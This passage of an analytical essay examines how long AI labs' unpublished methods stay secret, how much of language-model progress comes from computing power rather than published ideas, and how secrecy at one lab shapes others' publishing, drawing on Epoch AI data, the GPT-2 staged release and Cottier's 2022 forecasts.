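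He estimated 2.5 months. The lab employees he asked gave similar estimates, though he didn't conduct a proper survey. He thinks a technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and an outsider doesn't. Some companies restrict information to particular teams, and employees usually learn news of other labs no sooner than everyone else.

The figure concerns information that would help Shlegeris make AI safer, and isn't an estimate of how long a secret method lasts. He thinks algorithms have been the least important part of that information. Learning about a method is also much quicker than making it work. Shlegeris is unusually well informed, too, and a researcher who doesn't hear rumours from the labs would probably be further behind.

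His examples are more useful here than the average. He says people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the main result of the Chinchilla paper, on how to balance a model's size against the amount of training text, before DeepMind published it in 2022. If he is right, withholding the paper would have made little difference to those labs, but universities and smaller companies might have gone on training models that were too large for their data.

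It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic discovered this independently or Anthropic's founders learned of the result at OpenAI.

Shlegeris also thinks OpenAI understood long before other labs that more reinforcement learning for agents was not enough to produce very large improvements. A negative result like this can be especially valuable to a competitor, which would otherwise spend money finding it out, and it is easier to keep secret because there is no product to announce. But he suspects there are fewer important secrets than there used to be, because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones even though their developers have less computing power and worse data.

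### The gap between open and closed models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that between 1 January and 28 May 2026 the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch AI measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the last date on which it would have roughly matched the best model in the world. The gap for that day is the number of days since that date, and the four-month figure is the average of these gaps.

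On 1 May 2026, the leading open-weight model on the index was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points. It scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which came out on 18 November 2025. If an open-weight model has to outscore a closed model to catch up with it, K2.6 was about five and a half months behind.

Epoch AI used a more generous rule for deciding when an open-weight model had caught up with a closed one, because the scores are uncertain. It repeatedly drew new samples from the benchmark results and recalculated the index. If the open-weight model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples, it counted as having caught up, even if its original score was slightly lower. With the stricter rule, the average gap is six months.

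The gap in scores on a given day averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

None of these figures measures how long a secret lasts, partly because labs also differ in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used about eleven times as many for GPT-5, though Epoch AI calls the second estimate speculative. Even if Moonshot had known all of OpenAI's methods, it might still have been months behind, so the gap could be longer than the delay that secrecy causes.

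Shlegeris thinks the developers of open-weight models probably relied heavily on distillation, so their models are closer to the frontier than their methods are. A lab can also match another's score with a different method, without discovering the one that was withheld.

The estimated delay also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers concentrate more on the public ones. In DeepSeek's own tests in January 2025, R1 beat o1 on almost half the benchmarks. On Epoch AI's index, an improved version of R1 from May 2025 scored 142.2 and o1 scored 142.8, a difference too small to separate them. These results suggest that reaching o1's general level took somewhat longer than reaching its score in mathematics.

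The comparison may also omit the closed labs' best models, since labs don't always release them. For these reasons, a four-month gap is compatible with some secrets lasting a few weeks and others lasting years. The gap is better evidence of how long a company selling a closed model can expect to stay ahead of free alternatives.

### The secrets that hold

The known cases are also a biased sample. People know that o1 and AlphaFold 3 were reproduced because the attempts succeeded. If nobody else has found a lab's method, outsiders usually don't know it exists, so they can't count it.

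Suppose a lab withholds ten methods. Other groups find four of them after an average of five months, and the other six stay secret for at least three years. An outsider who studied only the four known cases would conclude that secrets last five months on average, when the average for all ten is at least 23 months.

A rival lab that rediscovers a method may also keep it private, as OpenAI and Anthropic apparently did with the Chinchilla result. In public, the secret would then appear to have lasted longer among frontier labs than it did. Estimates of rediscovery speed based on the known cases are therefore probably too high for outsiders, and may be too low for the leading labs.

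A fairer study would start with a list of everything a lab was withholding on a given date and follow each item for several years. Only the lab could make such a list, and even its own staff would not know what its competitors had found in private.

Some withheld methods seem to have gone more than a year before other labs reproduced them. OpenAI's work on o1 is an example if the count starts with Q*, since at least 14 months then passed before DeepSeek and Moonshot published their reports. Most of that time was before OpenAI announced o1, when other labs had heard rumours at most.

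GPT-4 is a less certain example. It came out in March 2023 and scores 126.0 on Epoch AI's index. Mixtral 8x22B, a large open-weight model that Mistral released 13 months later, scores 121.2. According to Shlegeris, OpenAI had finished the main part of GPT-4's training about seven months before the release, so its real lead was longer. But Mistral may have trailed because it had less computing power. Outsiders who developed their own optimization methods also couldn't check whether they had found the ones that made GPT-4's training predictable, because OpenAI's report left those out.

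The clearest candidate is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Anthropic first used it for Claude 3, released in March 2024. Two years later, Shlegeris still considered it a central example of something lab employees understood far better than outsiders, with very little public information about how the labs do it. Other groups have tried to train models with particular characters, but they have no full account to compare their methods with. Success is also harder to measure than in mathematics, so a group could fall well short of Anthropic's results without knowing it.

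Withheld methods may stay secret for longer if labs stop selling their best models. Shlegeris expects competition to keep forcing quick releases for now, but he thinks a lab that pulled well ahead by using AI for its own research would have less reason to release anything. Competitors would then have no product to test or outputs to copy, and they might not know the method existed.

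## How much of progress rests on ideas that a paper could pass on?

A lab can keep a method secret for years without holding anyone back if the method is worth little. Its value to a rival depends on how much of AI progress comes from better methods rather than more computing power. If nearly all of it comes from computing power, a rival can make up for an unpublished paper by buying more processors. Withholding methods could slow the rival a good deal if they account for a large part of progress.

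Researchers compare the two by expressing better methods as extra computing power:

effective compute = computing power × efficiency

Larch's method of choosing training text halves the computation needed to train a model. A lab that uses it on 1,000 processors can train a model in the time other labs would need with 2,000.

### Comparing 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate computing power from technique in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and estimated its training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For 16 large proprietary models they had to rely on an outsider's estimates. They then fitted this equation:

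log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(computing power) + period + developer + model

The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The period term is the same for all models released at about the same time, so it captures methods that the whole field adopted. The developer term captures what one company does better than others with the same computing power, which could be a private method, better data or more skilled engineers. The model term is the remainder.

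Dividing a term by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a multiple of computing power. The period term rose by 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5. A developer in late 2024 therefore needed less than a seventh of the computing power needed in early 2023 to get the same score.

At the frontier, this gain was small compared with the growth in computing power. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30% after a correction for guessing. The best model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85% and used about 5,000 times as much computing power.

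| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More computing power | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by the field | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Model | −1.3 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 |

Computing power alone accounts for more than all of the improvement. Its share of the top model's score rose from 77% to 88%, a range that the team rounds to 80–90%.

That figure is probably too high. The −1.3 in the table means that GPT-4.5 used its computing power less efficiently relative to other OpenAI models than Llama 2 did relative to other Meta models. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4.5 inefficiently, but the outside estimate of its computing power, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, may also be wrong. That estimate is about 60 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, a later model.

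The team repeated the analysis without such estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the top model, and still found that computing power mattered most. But it put V3's training at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, while Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, which DeepSeek built from V3. The team seems to have counted all of V3's parameters, although the model uses only 37 billion of them for each token. With the team's figure, the equation attributes about 80% of V3's improvement over Llama 2 to computing power, but with Epoch AI's it would attribute about 30%. Correcting the figures for every model of this kind would also change the 0.79, so the true share is uncertain.

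The study also excludes reasoning models, for lack of data on the computing power they use while answering. When the team added ten of them, including o1, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on scale, though scale still mattered most.

### What the developer differences mean

Nvidia and Microsoft used computing power about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek about 2.3 times as efficiently. The equation implies factors of roughly 10 for OpenAI and 9 for Anthropic, but both estimates are so imprecise that chance could explain them. Mertens and colleagues therefore have good evidence that some companies know how to get more from the same computing power, but little evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose secrets would matter most to a frontier rival.

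The team also found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models from the same developer, after adjusting for their release dates. Some of this variation reflects specialisation or luck, which no company could pass on in a paper.

An advantage that explains little of a 5,000-fold change can still save a lab a lot of time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the total computing power of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. A lab that added processors at that rate would need almost two years to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in efficiency.

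Technique matters more among smaller models. Google's Flan-UL2 scored above 15% on MMLU-Pro with about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did slightly better with a fiftieth as many. Using less computation lowered the log-odds by 1.4, while shared progress raised them by 0.7 and Nvidia's advantage over Google raised them by another 0.8.

Part of the explanation is that a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency matters more when developers are not also using thousands of times more computing power. Developers can also run many more experiments on small models than on large ones.

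Small models can learn from large ones too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of the computing power. Such figures usually leave out the computing power used to train the larger model. Some gains that seem to come from better techniques therefore depend on access to a strong model, which a paper can't provide.

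### Two published ideas

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, doubling every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to trace that increase to particular ideas.

One team took a small transformer, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements less than doubled the model's efficiency. Together, the improvements, including the transformer design itself, made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network language researchers had used before. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including estimates from other papers for better data and other changes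 the team did not test brought the total to only about 76 times.

The missing gains seem to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and fitted the formula

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is computing power, and 1.9 is the loss that no amount of training would remove. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. This small difference means that the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. At the amount of computing power typical of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, it would be very large.

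| Idea | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM | 352-fold |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The transformer and the Chinchilla result account for 88% of the total progress on a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally. Both reached the field through papers. Google published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla result in 2022. The Chinchilla paper corrected OpenAI's published advice from 2020, which had led labs to train large models on too little text.

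This strongly supports the view that a single paper can matter a great deal, but the method favors published ideas because outsiders can only test what they know about. Ho and colleagues' total is 6.5 times higher than this one. Secret methods could explain part of the difference, as could better data and many small improvements.

The exact multiples are also very uncertain. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and the team had to extrapolate to models trained with more than 100,000 times as much computing power as its LSTMs. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals ranging from 485 to nearly 36,000, though the two ideas account for most of the total in every case.

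If the pattern is right, the same paper is more useful to a lab with more processors. A lab that adopted the transformer in 2018 and never improved it would also seem to become more efficient every year, compared with an LSTM, because its models were growing. Rivals that keep adding computing power could therefore keep gaining from old papers while newer ones stay secret.

### Better data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran experiments on data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not do. Patel and Han combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, training was 12 times as efficient with the newest text as with the oldest, and 3.7 times as efficient with the newest recipe as with the oldest. They measured this on fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

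A paper can explain how to filter text, and the lab can release the filtered collection with it. But if data matters this much at the frontier, a lab could publish its full model design and still withhold most of what makes the model efficient. Some data would also be expensive to reproduce, since a rival that learned a lab had paid experts to write examples would still have to pay its own experts.

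Data may matter less for large models than the experiment suggests. Patel and Han suggest that a large model has room for text of mixed quality, while a small one can learn less and so depends more on what is in its training text. They also think better designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit their small runs could not measure.

### Catching up with less computing power

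Some labs hope better methods will make up for a shortage of processors. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI considered whether a lab outspent by that much could catch up by inventing methods faster, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs.

According to the paper, a lab with less money is unlikely to invent faster than the richest labs, because new methods need testing on large models and the richest labs can also pay for the best researchers. Training on the outputs of a leading lab's model probably reduces the computing power needed several times over, though the evidence is patchy.

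Labs do copy published methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. But rich labs read other groups' papers, so copying helps them too. A lab that learns a new method still has to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader will have moved on by then. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying has not spared them most of the research.

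Epoch AI concludes that poorer labs probably can't overcome a tenfold disadvantage, though it says this is a judgement based on limited evidence. It also points out that leading and poorer labs can copy each other, but this matters less when a leader is deciding whether to publish, because the leader already has its own method and only other labs gain immediately. Even so, a method that doubled their efficiency would only narrow a tenfold gap to fivefold.

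### How much time can one method save?

Effective compute gives a rough limit on how far one paper can speed up a rival. Suppose the rival's effective compute is E and grows by a factor of g every year, as it buys processors and adopts methods from other sources. After t years it has E × gᵗ. If the leader publishes a method that multiplies efficiency by f, the rival has f × E as soon as it can use the method. Without the paper, it reaches the same level when gᵗ = f. The time saved, in years, is therefore

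t = ln f / ln g

If the rival can't add processors, Ho and colleagues' estimate of efficiency growth gives a g of about 3. A frontier lab also adds processors. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models grows about fourfold a year, and some estimates for frontier models are as high as fivefold. Multiplying fivefold growth in computing power by threefold growth in efficiency gives a g of 15.

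*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, quotes typical values for f that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in 2025. He wrote that frontier companies often find improvements equivalent to having about 1.2 times the computing power, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times.

| Gain in efficiency (f) | Time saved if g = 3 | Time saved if g = 15 |
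|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.0 months | 0.8 months |
| 2 | 7.6 months | 3.1 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 10 months |

The rival may also discover the method on its own. If it would do so in two months, publication can save it at most two months, even if the formula gives a higher limit.

In the earlier example, a rival got Larch's method a year later if the lab kept it secret. With a g of 15, that rival could build an equally good model by other means after about three months. Until it found the method, it would stay about three months behind where it would have been if the lab had published.

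The yearly growth in efficiency is hard to measure. Published estimates include 3-fold, 6-fold and 16-fold, and Epoch AI's essay offers a guess of 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, core training methods have improved by only about 30% a year since 2018.

This disagreement has a limited effect here. If the rival's processors grow 3.3-fold a year, its effective compute grows by a factor (g) of about 4.3 a year on the sceptic's figure and 33 on Epoch AI's. A method that doubles efficiency then saves the rival 5.7 months on the sceptic's figure and 2.4 months on Epoch AI's. It can't save more than about seven months in either case, because new processors alone would double the rival's effective compute in that time.

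A university with a fixed number of processors could gain more. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. At that rate, a method that doubled efficiency would save the university about 20 months, provided it works on small models.

The time saved also adds up across papers. Ten methods that each multiply efficiency by 1.2 would together multiply it by 6.2 if they combined perfectly, saving about eight months when g is 15. They would probably combine less well, as the improvements in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments did. But g also depends partly on what other groups publish. If a rival had no new methods at all, its g would fall from 15 to 5, and it would need 5.2 months instead of 3.1 to make up for a missing doubling.

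### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers the training of a finished model, but most research computing goes into experiments. Final training runs took about 10% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A rival that reads a paper can skip some of the experiments behind it, especially if the paper reports results from a very large model. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

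Academic papers can rarely settle whether an idea will work at that scale. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that accepted papers on large general-purpose models typically used four processors, though most papers did not report how many they used.

However, a paper probably saves a frontier lab only a modest amount of experimentation. If one paper spared a rival a tenth of its experiments, that would free about as much computing capacity for other experiments as the rival normally adds in a month.

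Large training runs also make the effect of publication depend on when a paper appears. A rival that reads it just after starting a three-month run may have to wait for the next run to use the method. If the rival would have found the method itself within two months, publication doesn't make its next model arrive any sooner.

Other advances are hard to describe as gains in efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts RLHF, reasoning and the ability to handle images in this group, because they gave models new abilities or made them more useful. Choosing an f for such an idea is difficult, and for some tasks no affordable increase in computing power would replace it.

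Reasoning is a partial exception. Epoch AI reports an estimate that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests about as much as they would have with ten times the computing power. With an f of 10, the formula gives a limit of 10 to 25 months. DeepSeek and Moonshot roughly matched o1 four months after OpenAI announced it, so at least for them, the time needed to find the method was the tighter limit. Character training has no comparable test, and the formula can't be applied to it.

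The formula also treats g as constant, although better models can speed up the research that produces the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9%. They calculate that this effect would have to be at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or processors. A rival that gets a method early may therefore gain a little more than the formula gives. They think the effect has been growing, and the extra gain would be much larger if it passed 15%.

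Finally, the leader can benefit from its own paper once other groups improve on it. For example, OpenAI published advice on model size, which DeepMind then tested and corrected. The correction was worth about 3.7 times the computing power at 2023 scale, or nearly six months when g is 15. OpenAI may not have needed the help, since Shlegeris believes it found the mistake before DeepMind published. More recently, DeepSeek published GRPO, and Yu and colleagues published several fixes that DeepSeek was free to use.

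Publishing a method can therefore bring both the most capable model and rival models sooner, even though the leading lab already had the method. But the leader gets other groups' improvements to it only if those groups publish too.

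## Does one lab's secrecy make other labs more or less open?

Labs may decide whether to publish based on what their rivals do. If one lab's secrecy leads others to stop publishing, research could slow much more than it would from the loss of that lab's papers alone. But secrecy could also give a competitor a reason to release a similar model for free, which would undo some of the slowdown.

### An example with two labs

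Suppose labs A and B are equally advanced, and A has a new method. Publishing it would cost A $20 million in lost sales, because B would use the method too. If B also publishes its research, A gets B's improvements, worth $30 million to A. If B keeps them secret, A gets nothing in return. B faces the same choice about its own methods. Both labs can therefore go on publishing for years, but if one stops, the other has good reason to stop as well.

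Now suppose A is well ahead, and B is deciding whether to release its model's weights. Releasing them would cost B $20 million in sales. If A's model is closed, B's would be the best free model in the world and would attract users, job applicants and publicity worth $40 million. If A has already released a better model, B's would attract less interest, worth perhaps $10 million.

| Net gain from openness | If the other lab is open | If the other lab is secretive |
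|---|---|---|
| Close rival publishing a method | +$10 million | −$20 million |
| Follower releasing weights | −$10 million | +$20 million |

A leader's secrecy can therefore make its closest rivals withhold their methods while it encourages labs further behind to give their models away.

*Disclosure or secrecy?* (Mukherjee and Stern, 2009) models successive generations of researchers who each decide whether to disclose their findings. The benefits of secrecy don't depend on what later researchers do, while the benefits of disclosure depend partly on whether they use the disclosed findings. Under some conditions, either open science or general secrecy can sustain itself, and society is better off with open science. *Cumulative innovation, open source, and distance to frontier* models firms in a long research process that choose between patenting intermediate results and releasing them. They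 release them when research is expensive, when their work is highly complementary, and when they are different enough from one another and far from the frontier.

Neither model is about AI labs, and both leave open how strong these effects are in practice.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could turn a short prompt into several fairly coherent paragraphs. Researchers at the time normally put such a model online along with the paper. OpenAI published a paper on the method but released only the smallest of the model's four versions. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason. In May, OpenAI explained that it would release the larger versions gradually and study the effects at each stage.

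OpenAI also hoped to set an example. A senior member told Shevlane that the lab wanted publication habits to start changing before models became more dangerous. Competition affected the timing. In January 2019, Google researchers had mentioned writing realistic long articles as an exciting use for a similar model. OpenAI's staff expected Google to release its work in the usual way, and wanted to shape the discussion before Google did.

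| 2019 | OpenAI | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| February | Releases 124 million parameters | |
| May | Releases 355 million | Hugging Face promises to follow OpenAI's schedule |
| June | | A student announces a copy, then decides not to release it |
| August | Releases 774 million | AI21 Labs releases only a small model; two students release a full-size copy |
| September | | Salesforce releases a slightly larger model |
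| November | Releases 1.5 billion | |

Many machine-learning researchers disliked the policy. Howard described the response of academics who worked on language as largely negative in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). Some said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, told VentureBeat that the policy would hurt students and researchers with few resources but do little to stop malicious groups from copying the model. Others were annoyed that journalists had tried GPT-2 before scientists could. But some researchers thought the delay was a smart precaution, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

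Many groups could have copied GPT-2. Shevlane puts the computing cost at $25,000 to $50,000, and the training text came from public web pages.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had reproduced the largest version and would release it unless someone changed his mind. The project had taken him about 200 hours and about $43,000 worth of computing, which Google provided for free. He had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and the secrecy made the project more enticing. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, and his colleagues called Leahy and described how people might misuse the model, but he still leaned towards releasing it.

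A researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, then used a different argument to persuade Leahy to keep his copy of GPT-2 private. The researcher said GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but labs needed to get used to giving one another time with risky models before more powerful ones arrived. Leahy's copy turned out to be much weaker than the original.

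On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, released a full-size copy of GPT-2. Two days earlier, OpenAI had called coordination "difficult, but possible" and noted that nobody had yet released a model of that size. The students had originally wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get access to it. Google gave them $500,000 worth of computing. Gokaslan said they had wasted most of it, and thought a patient person could have done the work for less than $10,000.

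In September, the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose users could specify the style of the text it generated. Salesforce compared the release to computer security, where researchers need access to dangerous tools to guard against them. It had consulted outside experts but not OpenAI's policy team.

Several companies cooperated. AI21 Labs built a similar model called HAIM and released only a version with 345 million parameters, to match the size of the GPT-2 models then public. It considered the danger of fake news overstated and doubted that anyone could suppress the technology, but followed OpenAI's policy "for now" out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. Hugging Face also waited. An employee told Shevlane that releasing a large model would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work the company had borrowed, and that they expected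 OpenAI to release its own soon.

These companies lost little by waiting a few months, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they would have followed a permanent policy of secrecy. Companies could also enforce a decision more easily than universities could, because they reviewed papers before publication and worried about bad press. For example, Nvidia withheld the weights of an even larger model, which a senior member of OpenAI attributed to fear of bad publicity.

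By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. By November, it had found no strong evidence of misuse. It released the largest version that month, saying it was completing its original plan in order to give other developers a test case. The senior member admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

Shevlane considers the policy a partial success, because it took about four to seven months for a model like the largest GPT-2 to become available to anyone who wanted to misuse it. OpenAI would presumably have released the weights in February under the old custom, so the policy delayed public access by roughly as long. It probably had much less effect on groups that could afford to train their own version, because OpenAI had published the method.

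OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-2 made some companies more cautious and provoked other groups into copying the model. Those groups included the Brown students and a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. OpenAI had offered members of that team only limited access to GPT-2, so they built their own model, Grover, between April and late May. They published the training code but initially gave the largest version only to researchers who asked by email. OpenAI might have had fewer imitators if it had let more researchers study GPT-2.

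### Did other labs copy OpenAI's secrecy?

OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API in 2020 and kept the weights private. The Chinese company Inspur did the same with its model Yuan 1.0, and so did AI21 Labs with Jurassic-1. But AI21 Labs let anyone sign up to try Jurassic-1, and advertised this as a difference from GPT-3.

AI21 Labs would have had reason to use an API even if OpenAI had released GPT-3's weights. It planned to sell access to its model and, as VentureBeat reported, to challenge OpenAI's leading position in that business. Giving away its own weights would have made this harder. AI21 may therefore have learned from OpenAI how to organise access, but have kept its model closed for its own commercial reasons.

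Labs' increased secrecy after ChatGPT raises the same problem on a larger scale. Albergotti reported in February 2024 that Anthropic was publishing its safety research but withholding findings about capabilities for competitive reasons, and that Google had disclosed little about how its Gemini models worked. When he asked the head of a major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Meta was then the only large exception to this secrecy.

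These companies may have been imitating one another, but ChatGPT had shown all of them at once that language models could make money. That would have given each a stronger reason for secrecy even if its rivals had kept publishing. Google restricted its researchers' papers in early 2023, around the time OpenAI published its uninformative report on GPT-4, so neither had much time to observe the other's new policy.

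Google's experience fits the example of close rivals. OpenAI built ChatGPT on Google's transformer, then stopped disclosing how it made its best models. Google could no longer expect to learn as much from OpenAI as OpenAI had learned from Google, which made publishing less worthwhile. This plausibly explains why secrecy spread, but the available evidence can't distinguish it from the simpler explanation that the research had become valuable.

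### Releases that responded to closed models

Several groups have cited other labs' secrecy as a reason for releasing their own models. EleutherAI set out to replicate GPT-3 and released the weights, code and training data of GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. Meta followed in May with OPT-175B. Its researchers wrote that restricted access to large models had made it harder to study them and to reduce problems such as bias and toxic language. BigScience released BLOOM that summer and said it wanted full access to such models to extend beyond a few industrial labs.

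These groups also helped one another. Meta trained OPT-175B partly on text from the Pile, a dataset EleutherAI had assembled and published. One closed model can therefore lead to several open releases, each making the next easier.

But the response was slow, since OPT-175B arrived almost two years after GPT-3. Cottier guessed that OPT-175B and BLOOM would together speed up progress on practical tasks by about half a month (90% interval of zero to two months) and would make little difference to the development of larger models. The releases gave many more people access to an older level of capability, but did little to make up for the methods that leading labs were withholding.

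DeepSeek and Moonshot released much stronger models and described more of their methods, but it is harder to show that they were responding to another lab's secrecy. DeepSeek had published GRPO before OpenAI announced o1, so OpenAI's decision to hide o1's method can't be what led DeepSeek to start publishing. OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 came earlier and could have influenced both companies. Both also had less computing power than the leading American labs and were less well known abroad, so releasing a free model was a good way to attract users and researchers.

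Some evidence suggests that free models win users. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes a marketplace for AI models in which the balance between open and closed models shifts with their relative prices and capabilities. The number of developers of open-weight models has also grown faster than the number of developers of closed ones since 2023. Some of this growth would probably have happened even if the leading labs had been more open, because companies with no lead to protect could still gain publicity by releasing their models openly.

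On 5 August 2025, about six and a half months after DeepSeek-R1 appeared, OpenAI released open-weight models called gpt-oss under a licence that permits commercial use. If OpenAI was responding to a competitor, R1 is a more likely cause than any closed model, since developers could already download R1 and build products on it without paying OpenAI. One lab's openness would then have led another to release more, but the timing alone can't establish that R1 prompted the release. OpenAI kept its best models closed, so gpt-oss gave competitors little information about its newest methods.

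### Each company's own interest

A company may also choose a policy that suits it regardless of what other labs do. By publishing Megatron-LM, Nvidia made large models easier to train on the processors it sells. It had less reason to release the weights of its own model, because some customers would then not have needed to train one.

Google had a similar interest in the copies of GPT-2. Leahy, the Brown students and the teams behind Grover and CTRL all used Google's processors, and at least the students and Leahy paid nothing for them. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted more papers on models that were easiest to train on its hardware. The students had their own reasons for breaking OpenAI's release schedule, but they depended on Google, which was competing with Nvidia for customers.

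*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general version of this argument. In its mathematical model, a developer licenses an AI model to a company that builds an application with it, and a competing developer arrives later. The first developer chooses its licence fee and how much information and other help to provide. More openness makes its AI model cheaper to adapt and so increases use, but some of what it provides also makes switching to the competitor easier. However, a customer that switches loses some of what it has learned about working with the first AI model.

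The best policy depends on how much the customer learns:

- If it learns little, the developer should be fully open, charge a high fee, and let the customer leave later.
- If it learns a moderate amount, the developer should restrict openness to keep the customer.
- If it learns a great deal, the developer can lower the fee and be more open again, though not completely, because leaving has become costly for the customer.

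Two developers facing the same competitor could therefore make opposite choices because their customers differ. Xu and colleagues have not tested this against companies' behaviour. By openness they mean helping customers rather than disclosing training methods to rivals, so their account is more useful for explaining why a lab releases weights and software tools than why it withholds a paper.

A lab can make money from models whose weights it releases. Alibaba, for example, charges companies that want it to host and run its Qwen models. Developers had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of these models by August 2026, according to a Hugging Face report cited by Xu and colleagues. In July, a coalition of developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued in a public letter that open weights strengthen competition and keep customers from becoming dependent on one supplier.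 Cloud companies can also earn money by running models that others paid to train.

Meta released Llama's weights but offered Muse Spark only through its own applications and an API. This switch is difficult to explain as a reaction to secrecy, because Meta's main American competitors had not become more open in the meantime. But by then developers could choose among strong open-weight models from China, so another free model would have brought Meta less attention than the early Llama models did. Similarly, the follower in the two-lab example gains less from a release when another lab has already made one. Meta may also have decided that it had a better chance of selling its models.

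### How Cottier's forecasts turned out

In 2022, Cottier made several forecasts about publication that depend on these mechanisms. The forecasts about reactive openness (releases made in response to another group's secrecy) cover five years, ending in 2027.

| Forecast | Cottier's confidence | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The top three language-model developers will be more closed every year than in 2022 | 70% | Correct so far |
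| Google will openly release fewer of its best language models | 65% | Correct so far |
| For five years, some developer will match the leaders within a year and spread the abilities on purpose | 70% | Likely to be correct |
| For five years, groups with less money will create enough demand to persuade such a developer | 80% | Demand continues, but its influence is unclear |

His first forecast was about whichever three companies led in a given year. Google has since combined DeepMind with its other main AI team, and Anthropic has joined the leaders, but the choice of three does not change the result. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withhold important methods. OpenAI's gpt-oss is only a partial exception because it was not the company's best model.

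Cottier may have underestimated how quickly this would happen. Nearly all the developers he studied had published their algorithms and hyperparameters, and he thought they still had strong reasons to do so, such as attracting researchers. OpenAI left such details out of its GPT-4 report the following March.

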